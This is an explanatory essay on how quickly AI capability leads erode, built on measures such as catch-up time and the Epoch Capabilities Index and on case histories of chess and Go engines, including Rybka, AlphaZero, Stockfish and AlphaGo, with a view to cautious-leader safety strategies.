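# How Quickly Frontier AI Capability Leads Erode, and What That Means for Safety Strategy

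## What a capability lead is and how to measure how long it lasts

A capability lead is the margin by which one developer's best AI system outperforms every rival's on the same test. Leads matter for AI safety because a developer that is ahead can slow down without losing first place to a less careful competitor. Deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than possible, so that safety work can keep up, is called pacing. Some proposals for safe AI development rely on a cautious-leader strategy, in which a safety-minded developer gets ahead and uses part of its lead to make AI safe. The length of the lead then limits how much safety work the developer can do. If rivals would catch up in three months, the leader can hold back for about three months at most before it loses first place.

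### Calendar lag, catch-up time and time at the top

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given time. People often say a developer is some number of months behind the frontier, which can mean several things. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to match the leader if the leader stopped completely. Time at the top is how long one system holds first place on a ranking before another system, including a newer one from the same developer, passes it.

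Suppose that on 1 January a leader releases a system that scores 160 on some capability scale, while the follower's best system scores 154. The leader first reached 154 on 1 July of the previous year, so the calendar lag is six months. The follower gains 1.5 points a month. If the leader stopped work on 1 January, the follower would reach 160 on 1 May, so the catch-up time is four months. But the leader keeps working and releases a system that scores 163 on 1 March. The January system's time at the top is therefore two months, even though the follower is still three points short of its score.

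The same six-point lead between the same two developers can be described as six months, four months or two months, depending on the measure. Estimating how long a leader could pause requires the catch-up time. This is also the hardest of these measures to observe, because leading developers seldom stop work entirely, so it has to be forecast. Time at the top is easy to observe but can be misleading. It gets shorter whenever releases come more often, and a run of short times at the top can occur even if one developer stays ahead throughout.

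### Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index

All of this needs a scale. For games the usual one is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which only the differences between players have meaning. If the stronger side is $D$ points ahead, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For a gap of 100 points, the stronger engine's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 0.64 points per game. Over a hundred games that is 64 points, for instance from 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses. The expected score rises to 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for 400. An engine with a 100-point lead is therefore clearly better, but it will still lose plenty of games, and establishing the lead takes a long match.

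AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's Elo rating at around 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. The engine Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 in 2006, and the best engine was rated 3558 by July 2020. Comparisons between the human and engine ratings are rough because they come from separate pools of players. Elo points measure the chance of beating an opponent and, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, do not translate into anything else.

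Researchers mostly test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. It predicts the model's score as $\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a steeper slope means that scores climb faster as capability rises. The method fits all these values together to best match the recorded scores. Models tested on several benchmarks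 link the easy ones to the hard ones. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

The frontier on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress. The scores are not precise enough to settle differences that small. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which shifts old scores. In its count of leading models through June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. On the data of 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, which ends GPT-5.5 Pro's time at the top after 47 days. The 90% interval around each of the September scores is about six points wide.

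A deeper limitation is that the index represents a model's ability with one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge cannot be done cleanly. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A developer can therefore lead in one area while trailing on the index.

Dated scores, though, can be used to estimate both a calendar lag and a catch-up time for real rivals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, which gives a calendar lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. (Epoch AI's later score for Kimi K3 is almost two points higher and still falls between the same two models.)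 For the catch-up time, scaling01 extended Moonshot's trend, which reaches the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026. That is 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% interval of about 7 to 10.6 months. The two figures differ because a big jump by the leader lengthens the catch-up time at once but doesn't change the date when the leader passed the follower's present level, so the calendar lag stays the same.

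### Better methods or more computing power

How long a lead lasts probably depends a good deal on its source. An algorithmic lead comes from better methods, which rivals can learn or rediscover. Knowledge passes between developers through papers, staff moves, conversation or reconstruction, a process called spillover. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The diffusion rate is the share of the remaining gap that spillover and distillation close each month. A compute lead comes from having more computing power for training, experiments and use, which rivals can't acquire from published research.

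In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated how much hardware and software had each contributed to progress in older fields. Her usual method was to estimate how much of the overall improvement faster computers alone would have produced and credit the rest to software. Chess programs gained around fifty Elo points a year over four decades, so a 100-point lead equaled about two years of ordinary progress. Her estimates are consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year over three decades, again with about half from hardware. Across the fields she surveyed, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

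The chess estimate is uncertain. An earlier book by David Levy and Monty Newborn accounted for the rise in ratings between 1978 and 1989 with hardware alone. That would mean almost no software progress in eleven years, which Grace finds implausible, but nobody had a clean measurement to replace it.

Solvers give cleaner evidence because testers ran successive versions on the same or nearly the same machines. SAT solvers, which look for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, compete in a regular contest. The organisers used identical processors in 2007 and 2009 and somewhat newer ones, with more memory, in 2011. Grace found that the best solving time fell by about 19% a year on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that were reused across contests, though her overall figure for SAT solvers is nearer 10%. Progress was much faster in mixed integer programming, which finds the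 best plan when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Testers ran versions of the commercial solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on fixed hardware, so the gain came from software. Grace concludes that the mixed integer programming algorithms she looked at roughly doubled in speed every year. She warns that the field drew attention because it had improved so much, so its rate of progress is likely to be at the high end.

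A jump in chess ratings at the end of 2008 shows how easily the two sources get mixed up. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose sharply when a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1. The association had just moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. Two other rating lists kept their old hardware and also show a jump, so the new engine really was much stronger. But the Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points, which is about what the average program on that list gained in the changeover. Anyone reading only the Swedish list would have attributed the gain from the new hardware to the engine.

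Developers of chess engines and solvers could all buy computers on the same market, and testers usually ran rival programs on equal machines, so a lead in those fields almost had to come from better algorithms. (Go is messier, since programs on the main Go server could run on any hardware and tended to use more powerful machines for more important competitions.) How fast those leads eroded is good evidence of how fast rivals learn a method, but poor evidence of how fast a rival short of computing power would catch up.

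Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay concludes that poorer developers probably can't make up for such a gap by copying. Even if they learned a new method on the day of its release, they would need perhaps three months for a fresh training run, during which the leader would move on. The richer developer also picks up the poorer one's ideas. Distillation looks like the best route, and the essay's weak guess is that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, but not the tenfold that would be necessary. That guess rests on a handful of examples, measured in ways that don't compare well, so it could easily be off. If it is about right, a leader with better methods and more compute should expect to lose its advantage in methods much sooner than its advantage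 in compute.

### What rivals see

Rivals learn faster when the leader discloses more, and there are broadly three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, rivals see only a result, such as a program winning a match or a model getting a record score. Even this helps them, because it proves the result is possible and makes it easier to justify spending money on it. At the next level, the leader publishes the method, and rivals have to rebuild it and pay for their own training. At the highest, rivals get the code or the trained model and can run it the same day. Language models are classed in a similar way as open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, or closed, meaning they are available only through the developer's service.

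Leads should shrink faster with each step up in disclosure. The history of chess, Go, solvers, protein structure prediction and language models allows a rough check, since developers in those fields disclosed very different amounts. Early evidence from Grace hints that open code may help followers more than it moves the frontier. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess engine at the time, said it would not be nearly as strong without ideas from two open-source engines. Yet Grace found no general speed-up in the rating lists that she could attribute to open source, and almost no progress at the top after 2008.

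### When the clock starts and stops

Comparing such different fields requires one rule for every case. Under this rule, a lead starts with the first public demonstration of a new level of capability and ends when a rival first reaches that level on a comparable test. The demonstration can be a match, a competition result, a published score or a release.

The measured length of a lead depends on what counts as "matching" or "comparable" performance. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026 if a statistical tie counted as a match, and by six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The choice of test can matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private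 ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some developers tune their models to the public tests, so a match on a public benchmark may make a lead look shorter than it is.

Time to parity by this rule is the closest observable measure of catch-up time. The important difference is that the leader usually kept working, so a follower could learn from the leader's later releases while closing the gap to the earlier one. If the leader had stopped completely, the follower might have taken longer. The rule also treats a rival that was already close to the same result as if it had caught up by copying. It ignores cost too, so a rival that reaches the same score at ten times the expense still counts as level.

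The rule's largest omission is unreleased systems. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, and the rule counts none of that time. Epoch AI warns that its own figures have the same problem, because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Followers have private systems too, and the delays cancel out if both sides wait equally long before release. But a cautious leader is the kind of developer most likely to wait longer, and the measured time then probably understates how long it was ahead, by an amount that outsiders usually cannot check.

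## Chess engines: Rybka's secret code and AlphaZero's published method

Chess has one of the longest records of AI systems overtaking one another. Volunteers have played programs against each other and published the ratings since the 1980s, so it is usually easy to find when a program took the lead and when a rival caught up. Two leads stand out. Rybka, a commercial program whose author kept the code secret, went far ahead at the end of 2005. AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in December 2017, beat the best conventional engine after a few hours of training. DeepMind published how AlphaZero worked but did not release the program.

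The lead of the most famous chess computer, IBM's Deep Blue, is harder to measure. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, but it played no rated games against other programs afterwards, so nobody knows when they caught up. In late 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the then world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. IBM's lead therefore lasted at most nine and a half years, and probably much less.

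### Rybka pulls away

Chess engines of Rybka's time had two main parts, both written by hand. A search looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scored the positions it reached, roughly in pawns. Vasik Rajlich, an International Master, began writing Rybka in 2003. An early version finished 53rd of 54 in an online tournament in January 2004. In December 2005 he released a free test version and then a commercial one, and that month Rybka won a tournament in Paderborn that included most of the established engines.

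A year later Rybka had no close rival. In *Rybka's immortal game*, Doggers printed a rating list for single-processor programs that had Rybka 2.2 at 2972 points and the next engine, Loop, at 2853. That gap of 119 points was larger than the gap between second place and tenth. Jeroen Noomen, who wrote Rybka's opening moves and so was not a neutral source, told Doggers that the gap between first and second had never been so large. Noomen had run about 650 games between Rybka 2.2 and Fritz 10, and Rybka scored 65%. That score implies a lead of about 108 Elo points, somewhat less than the 140 points between them on the list but still very large.

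Rajlich attributed the advantage mainly to the evaluation function. He gave Doggers an example in which White has an extra pawn but, in Doggers's view, winning chances worth no more than half a pawn. Fritz 9 scored the position at 0.86 pawns for White. Rybka 1.0 did worse, scoring it at 1.30, because it was weak in endings, but Rybka 1.2 gave a sensible 0.57.

The gap narrowed as rivals released new versions. Before Rybka 3 came out, one rating list for four-processor machines had Rybka 2.3.2a at 3095 and Naum 3 at 3023, a lead of 72 points. In September 2007 the engine Zappa beat Rybka 5.5 to 4.5 in a match. The result is weak evidence of parity, because ten games are too few to measure a gap of that size. In one of the games, Rybka gave up a pawn to avoid a draw and lost.

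Ratings on the same computer give a better date. ChessBase's *Rybka, Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* (2008) reproduces the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which includes results from an old single-processor machine. On that machine, Rybka 1.2, from June 2006, had 2902 points. Fritz 11, which went on sale in late 2007, had 2919, so a rival took about 17 months to reach Rybka's mid-2006 level. Counting from Rybka's first test version in December 2005, which was presumably weaker, the lead lasted at most about two years. The margins of error are 25 to 33 points, and Hiarcs 11.1, released before Fritz 11, had 2875, so the lead was shorter if a statistical tie counts as parity.

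### Which engine caused the jump of 2008

By the time Fritz 11 had matched the old Rybka, Rajlich was close to releasing a much stronger one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) took the best rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and looked for sudden jumps above the trend. It found none as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The only notable departure it reported was a jump of about four years in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 and faster computers arrived together.

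The Swedish testers also ran Deep Rybka 3 on the old machine, so ChessBase's figures show how much of the gain came from the engine and how much from the new computer. On the old machine, the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1, was rated 2925 and Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3066. On the new machine, Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3227. The engine therefore accounted for 141 points of the 302-point rise, or about half, and the computer for the other 161. This split is rough because Deep Rybka 3's old-machine rating rests on 190 games and could be off by 50 points either way.

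Rybka's lead was nearly the same on both computers. Deep Rybka 3 was 142 points ahead of Deep Fritz 11 on the new machine and 147 ahead of Fritz 11 on the old one. Grace found that chess programs improved by fifty points a year over four decades, so the lead was equal to almost three years of progress. Rajlich's better software nearly made up for an older computer, since Deep Rybka 3 on the old single-processor machine came within 19 points of Deep Fritz 11 on the new one.

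### How Rybka's ideas reached its rivals

Rajlich never published Rybka's code, but he sold the program, so anyone could run it and take it apart. In May 2007 a programmer using the name Yuri Osipov released an engine called Strelka. Users soon noticed that it gave the same analysis as Rybka 1.0 in many positions and shared some of its bugs. Osipov said he had started from Fruit, an engine whose code was public, and tuned the evaluation to match Rybka's as closely as possible. If so, this was a kind of manual distillation. When Osipov released Strelka's source code in January 2008, Rajlich said it was obviously a copy of Rybka 1.0 and claimed it as his own.

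A more serious leak came in May 2009, nine months after the release of Rybka 3. Programmers using pseudonyms posted the complete source code of an engine called IPPOLIT online and placed it in the public domain. Rajlich said they had decompiled Rybka, turning the program he sold back into readable code. They denied it, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Rybka* notes that he offered no evidence. Some of the main chess forums banned posts about software of doubtful legal status, so few people heard of IPPOLIT before October.

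According to the Chessprogramming wiki, programmers learned much about how Rybka worked from Strelka and IPPOLIT. They found tables that valued particular combinations of pieces, and several methods for focusing the search. Rybka searched less promising moves to a much shallower depth, dropped lines that already looked hopeless, and searched deeper when one move stood out from the alternatives. Other programmers could now copy these techniques without repeating the experiments behind them.

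Robert Houdart did so with Houdini, which he first released in May 2010 and based largely on IPPOLIT and its successor RobboLito. Testers at two of the main rating lists at first left it out because of the dispute over its origins. In early 2011, Houdini beat Rybka 4, the successor to Rybka 3, by 23.5 to 16.5 in a 40-game match, which implies a lead of about 60 rating points.

How long Rybka 3's lead lasted depends on which rival counts. Houdini's first release came 21 months after Rybka 3, and its match win about 30 months after. The 21-month figure is probably closer, since a program 60 points ahead of Rybka 4 must have passed Rybka 3's level some time before. If IPPOLIT was as close a copy as Rajlich believed, the lead lasted only nine months for anyone willing to use IPPOLIT. This can't be settled without fair ratings of IPPOLIT from 2009.

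Rajlich stayed at the top of the rating lists from the end of 2005 until 2010, much longer than any of these periods, by replacing each version of Rybka before rivals could pass it. Had he stopped after Rybka 1.2, Fritz and Shredder would have caught up in about a year and a half.

### What Rybka took from earlier engines

Rajlich, too, had borrowed from another engine, Fruit, whose author, Fabien Letouzey, published its source code up to version 2.1. In a December 2005 interview reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, Rajlich said he had gone through that code "forwards and backwards and took many things." He thought several other engines had also improved a lot because of it, and his "wild guess" was that Rybka would have been 20 points weaker without Fruit.

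In June 2011 the International Computer Games Association, which runs the computer world championship, ruled that he had taken more than ideas and had plagiarised Fruit and an older engine called Crafty. It removed the four world titles Rybka had won from 2007 to 2010 and banned him for life. Letouzey and other chess programmers had asked for action in an open letter.

The ruling remains disputed. Rajlich maintained that Rybka's source code was original. Søren Riis, a computer scientist who moderated a Rybka forum, argued that the investigators were mostly Rajlich's competitors and that parts of their evidence were misleading. The Dutch computer chess association refused to apply the ban. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, gave the games association a warning over its disciplinary procedure. The evidence on Crafty is the stronger part of the case, since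 early versions of Rybka contained a known Crafty bug. But those versions, from around 2004, were weak, so Crafty's code can't be the reason Rybka later led.

Fruit is more relevant, but it probably still explains only a small part of Rybka's lead. Everyone could read Fruit 2.1's code, and by late 2006 other programmers had built on it too. On the list that Doggers printed, Toga II, which started from that code, had 2835 points, and Letouzey's own Fruit 2.2.1 had 2820. Rybka 2.2 was about 140 points above them. So open code helped raise the level of the whole field, but Rybka's margin came from work that Rajlich had not shared.

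### Stockfish and the testing network

Houdini held first place until the open-source engine Stockfish passed it. Tord Romstad released Stockfish's ancestor, Glaurung, in 2004, and Marco Costalba turned it into Stockfish in 2008. Stockfish was good but not the best for some years. It began to rise in 2013, when its developers set up Fishtest, a network through which volunteers lend their computers to test changes to the engine.

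When a developer proposes a change, Fishtest plays the new version against a reference version, often for tens of thousands of games, and stops once the result is statistically clear in either direction. Chess programmers need so many games because most improvements are worth only a few Elo points, too few to detect in a short match. Stockfish gained 120 points in the first twelve months and reached the top of all the major rating lists. By November 2026 Fishtest had used more than 20,900 years of processor time and played over 10.3 billion games.

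In 2014 Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines, after narrowly losing the previous year's final to Houdini 3. Houdini's lead had therefore lasted about three years.

Houdart's program later returned to the top. Houdini 5, released in November 2016, was by his account about 200 points stronger than the previous version. Critics alleged that Houdini 5 and 6 were derived from Stockfish 8, whose licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code. TCEC's organisers revoked Houdini's titles, and the company that sold Houdini 6 conceded the point when it settled a lawsuit from the Stockfish team. Open code thus let a competitor regain first place within a single release, and it took a leak and legal action to establish how.

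### AlphaZero's match with Stockfish 8

AlphaZero evaluates positions with a neural network instead of a hand-written function. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores the moves that the network rates highly. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess and had it play against itself, adjusting the network towards the moves that led to better results. DeepMind had used nearly the same method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

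In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that AlphaZero reached Stockfish's level after four of its nine hours of training.

*Truth From Zero?* (2017) points out that a score of 64 to 36 is a lead of only about 100 Elo points. It also sets out the objections to the match conditions:

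- Stockfish had exactly one minute for every move, so it could not save time on an obvious recapture and spend it at a critical moment.
- It played without its usual library of openings and without the tables that give perfect play once six or fewer pieces remain.
- Its 64 parallel threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for stored positions, which critics said made deep searches less accurate.

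DeepMind had also released just ten of the games, all of them wins for AlphaZero.

Most of these objections no longer applied a year later, when the full paper appeared in *Science*. McGourty describes a new match of 1,000 games in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish 8 ran in the configuration it had used at TCEC. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, for a score of 574.5 to 425.5. It also beat Stockfish 9 and a version of Stockfish with an opening book.

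AlphaZero was stronger, but by less than the first match suggested. The new score corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, half the original figure, and with 1,000 games the margin of error is under ten points. The critics were wrong that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions, but probably right that the conditions of the first match had hurt it.

AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 44 conventional processor cores, and there is no neutral way to equate the two. Matches with unequal thinking time, also reported in *Science*, allow a partial comparison. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time but lost with a thirtieth, so its lead was worth somewhere between a tenfold and a thirtyfold cut in its own computing. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, so nearly all of its strength came from choosing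 which positions to examine.

### Leela Chess Zero draws level

DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in a public tournament and did not release the trained network, so anyone who wanted a program like it had to build one from the published description. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, and others released the first version of Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, five weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaZero. They adapted it from Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on the same ideas, and volunteers lent their computers for the self-play games. But the program needed more than a year of donated computing to become as strong as the best engines.

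Each TCEC season ends with a 100-game final between the two best engines. The table lists the finals between Stockfish and Leela that show when the change happened, and the 2026 final for comparison. The last column converts the score into Elo points.

| Season | Played | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Nov 2018 – Feb 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| 15 | Mar – May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
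| 17 | early 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17 |
| 18 | May – Jul 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| 19 | Aug – Oct 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 23 | Aug – Nov 2022 | Stockfish | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 25 | Aug – Oct 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 52–48 | 14 |
| 28 | Jun – Sep 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
| 29 | Jan – Apr 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 59–41 | 63 |

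With so many draws, a 100-game final has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way, so each of the 2019 and 2020 finals shows little more than that the two engines were about equally strong. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports a Leela win in another event, by a score that is also consistent with near-equal strength.

Season 14, in February 2019, is the best date for Leela's parity with AlphaZero, though the two can only be compared indirectly, through Stockfish. AlphaZero was about 52 points stronger than Stockfish 8. In Season 14 Leela was level with a Stockfish that had more than two further years of development and was very likely at least 50 points stronger than Stockfish 8. By that estimate, AlphaZero's lead lasted about 14 months. Counting to Leela's first title, in May 2019, gives a more cautious 17 months.

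Stockfish seems to have closed the same gap as Leela at about the same time through ordinary improvement, since the version that narrowly won Season 14 still had a hand-written evaluation. The time to parity therefore overstates how much rivals gained from the published method. The method did spread quickly, though, and by July 2019 neural-network engines made up half of TCEC's top division.

Fourteen months is a little shorter than the 17 and 21 months it took rivals to match Rybka 1.2 and Rybka 3. A difference of a few months across three cases is only weak evidence that publishing a method speeds up followers. Both engines were also only partly disclosed. Rybka's rivals had no description of its methods, but they had a working copy they could test and decompile. Leela's developers had a description of AlphaZero's method, but they had to repeat the whole training run with far less computing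 power than Google.

### A small network on an ordinary processor

In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network much smaller than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's network needs specialised chips to run at a useful speed. Stockfish used a design from programmers of computer shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, called an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again for each position. That makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor, so Stockfish could keep its own search, which looks at millions of positions a second, and replace only the evaluation.

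Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020. In tests against Stockfish 11, it won about ten times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. The program still used the hand-written evaluation for some positions until the developers removed it in July 2023.

Stockfish won its title back without the network, however. The version that beat Leela in Season 18 dates from June 2020 and still used the hand-written evaluation. The network's effect was clearer later, as Stockfish's margin over Leela grew from 24 points in that final to about 60 in 2022. Stockfish has won every TCEC final since Season 18. Leela came close again in 2023, and a year later it finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in a side event, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. The two drew their match, but Stockfish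 lost ground to Leela in games against weaker opponents.

This was the second time an open project had absorbed a rival's central idea. The Stockfish developers did it about 32 months after DeepMind's announcement, and their version ran on cheaper hardware than the original.

### Old versions on new computers

Chess rivals can all buy the same processors, so only better software can put one of them ahead. One test of how much software contributed to progress compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish searched about 10 million positions a second on a good desktop processor from 2013 and 78 million on one from 2021, about eight times as many. The tester simulated this hardware difference by giving one version more thinking time than the other.

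Over those eight years, hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the gain in Elo and software for 50 to 70%. That is close to Grace's estimate of about half each for earlier decades, and to the nearly even split in the Swedish jump of 2008. Software's share rises over longer periods because each further doubling of speed adds fewer points. The games were very fast, so the result may not hold at tournament speed.

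In a test over a longer gap, a 2021 version of Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, with both running on the same modern computer. The result shows that better hardware can't make up for old software, but a perfect score can't be used to estimate how many rating points the newer software added.

### Who leads in 2026

Stockfish still leads. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title, defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won Season 29 by 59 to 41, its twelfth title in a row. Reckless, a relative newcomer by Arseniy Surkov, had kept Leela out of the final. The score is equivalent to a lead of about 63 Elo points, similar to the margins in 2022 and 2025.

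That figure is not directly comparable with AlphaZero's 52 points over Stockfish 8, because the TCEC organisers now choose lopsided opening positions to reduce draws. Only 36 of the 100 games in the 2026 final were drawn, against 81 in Season 14. A different set of openings would give a different gap. Stockfish was also the top engine on ordinary processors in November 2026, with a rating of about 3650 on one of the main lists.

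Stockfish's lead is unusual because its latest code is public. Going by the pattern of Fruit and IPPOLIT, it should have lost first place long ago. It has probably kept its lead because of Fishtest, through which volunteers provide test games at a scale that few competitors could pay for. A competitor can copy the current program in an afternoon, but it would need a comparable supply of test games to find the next improvements.

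## Go programs after AlphaGo

Go was much harder for computers than chess. Players place stones on a board with 361 points, and a game can last hundreds of moves, so the kind of search that made chess engines strong produced weak Go programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional when it defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. DeepMind announced the win and published the method in January 2016. It published the method of a much stronger version in October 2017, but it never released the code or the trained networks. Go programmers therefore had about as much to work from as the chess programmers who later rebuilt AlphaZero.

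### Four versions of AlphaGo

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions of AlphaGo by playing them against each other at five seconds a move. The last column of the table lists the chips each version used in those games, either graphics processors (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks.

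| Version | Made public | Best-known result | Elo | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Jan 2016 | Beat Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Mar 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Jan 2017 | Won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

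Ten months after AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 Elo points higher and used a twelfth as many chips. With a gap that large, AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 600.

Master also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the year Go programs became superhuman. Right after the match, Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that AlphaGo would play no more matches. They promised one last paper, which they hoped other developers would use to build strong programs of their own.

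### How AlphaGo Zero learns

The earlier versions started by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, as AlphaZero later did in chess. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each one follows moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that the search has rarely tried. The search then gives each move a share according to how often it was visited.
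3. The program picks its move using those shares and plays on against itself until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's shares, and its estimate of the winner moves closer to the actual result.

The training minimises a single quantity for each position:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $p$ gives the network's move probabilities, $v$ is its estimate of the result, $\pi$ gives the search's shares, and $z$ is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The term $(z - v)^2$ shrinks as the estimate improves, and $-\pi^\top \log p$ shrinks as the probabilities approach the search's shares. The final term keeps the network's parameters, $\theta$, from growing too large.

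The method works because searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network would pick unaided, which gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate. The next search then starts from the improved network. Search still matters a great deal after training. Silver and colleagues rated the fully trained network at 3,055 without search, more than 2,000 points below its rating with search.

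AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after training for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. The version in the table had a larger network and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

Other developers could repeat this without DeepMind's code because the paper contained nearly everything they needed. The method uses no human games, so they had no data to collect, and it needs only one network, one search procedure and one training formula. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) list the few settings that DeepMind left out. One was a constant that controls how far the search strays from the network's preferred moves, and they found a good value by experiment.

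DeepMind also didn't report how much hardware played the training games, but the paper gives a thinking time of about 0.4 seconds per move, which allows a rough estimate. If a game lasts around 200 moves, the three-day run needed about 12 years of machine time, or about 1,500 machines running at once. The 40-day run needed more than 70 years. The main thing rivals lacked was computing power.

### Fine Art

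The Chinese technology company Tencent was among the first to follow AlphaGo, with a program called Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese). Fine Art's team had 13 researchers, according to TechNode (2017). Tencent first considered the project on 28 January 2016, when DeepMind published its first AlphaGo paper, according to a timeline posted in the forum thread *Games from 10th UEC Cup*. By the end of June, Fine Art played like a strong amateur. It first beat a professional on 23 August, about seven months after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result.

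It is harder to say when Fine Art reached the level AlphaGo had shown against Lee Sedol. In November 2016, eight months after that match, Fine Art won five of six games against Park Junghwan, a leading Korean professional. From mid-February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against world and national champions. But these games were played online, while AlphaGo had beaten Lee in formal games with two hours per side. A delay of eight to eleven months is therefore a guess, and probably too short.

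In March 2017 Tencent's Fine Art won the Computer Go UEC Cup in Tokyo, winning all eleven of its games against a field that included Facebook's Darkforest. AlphaGo did not take part, as Quartz noted. Nobody outside Tencent seems to have known what hardware Fine Art used.

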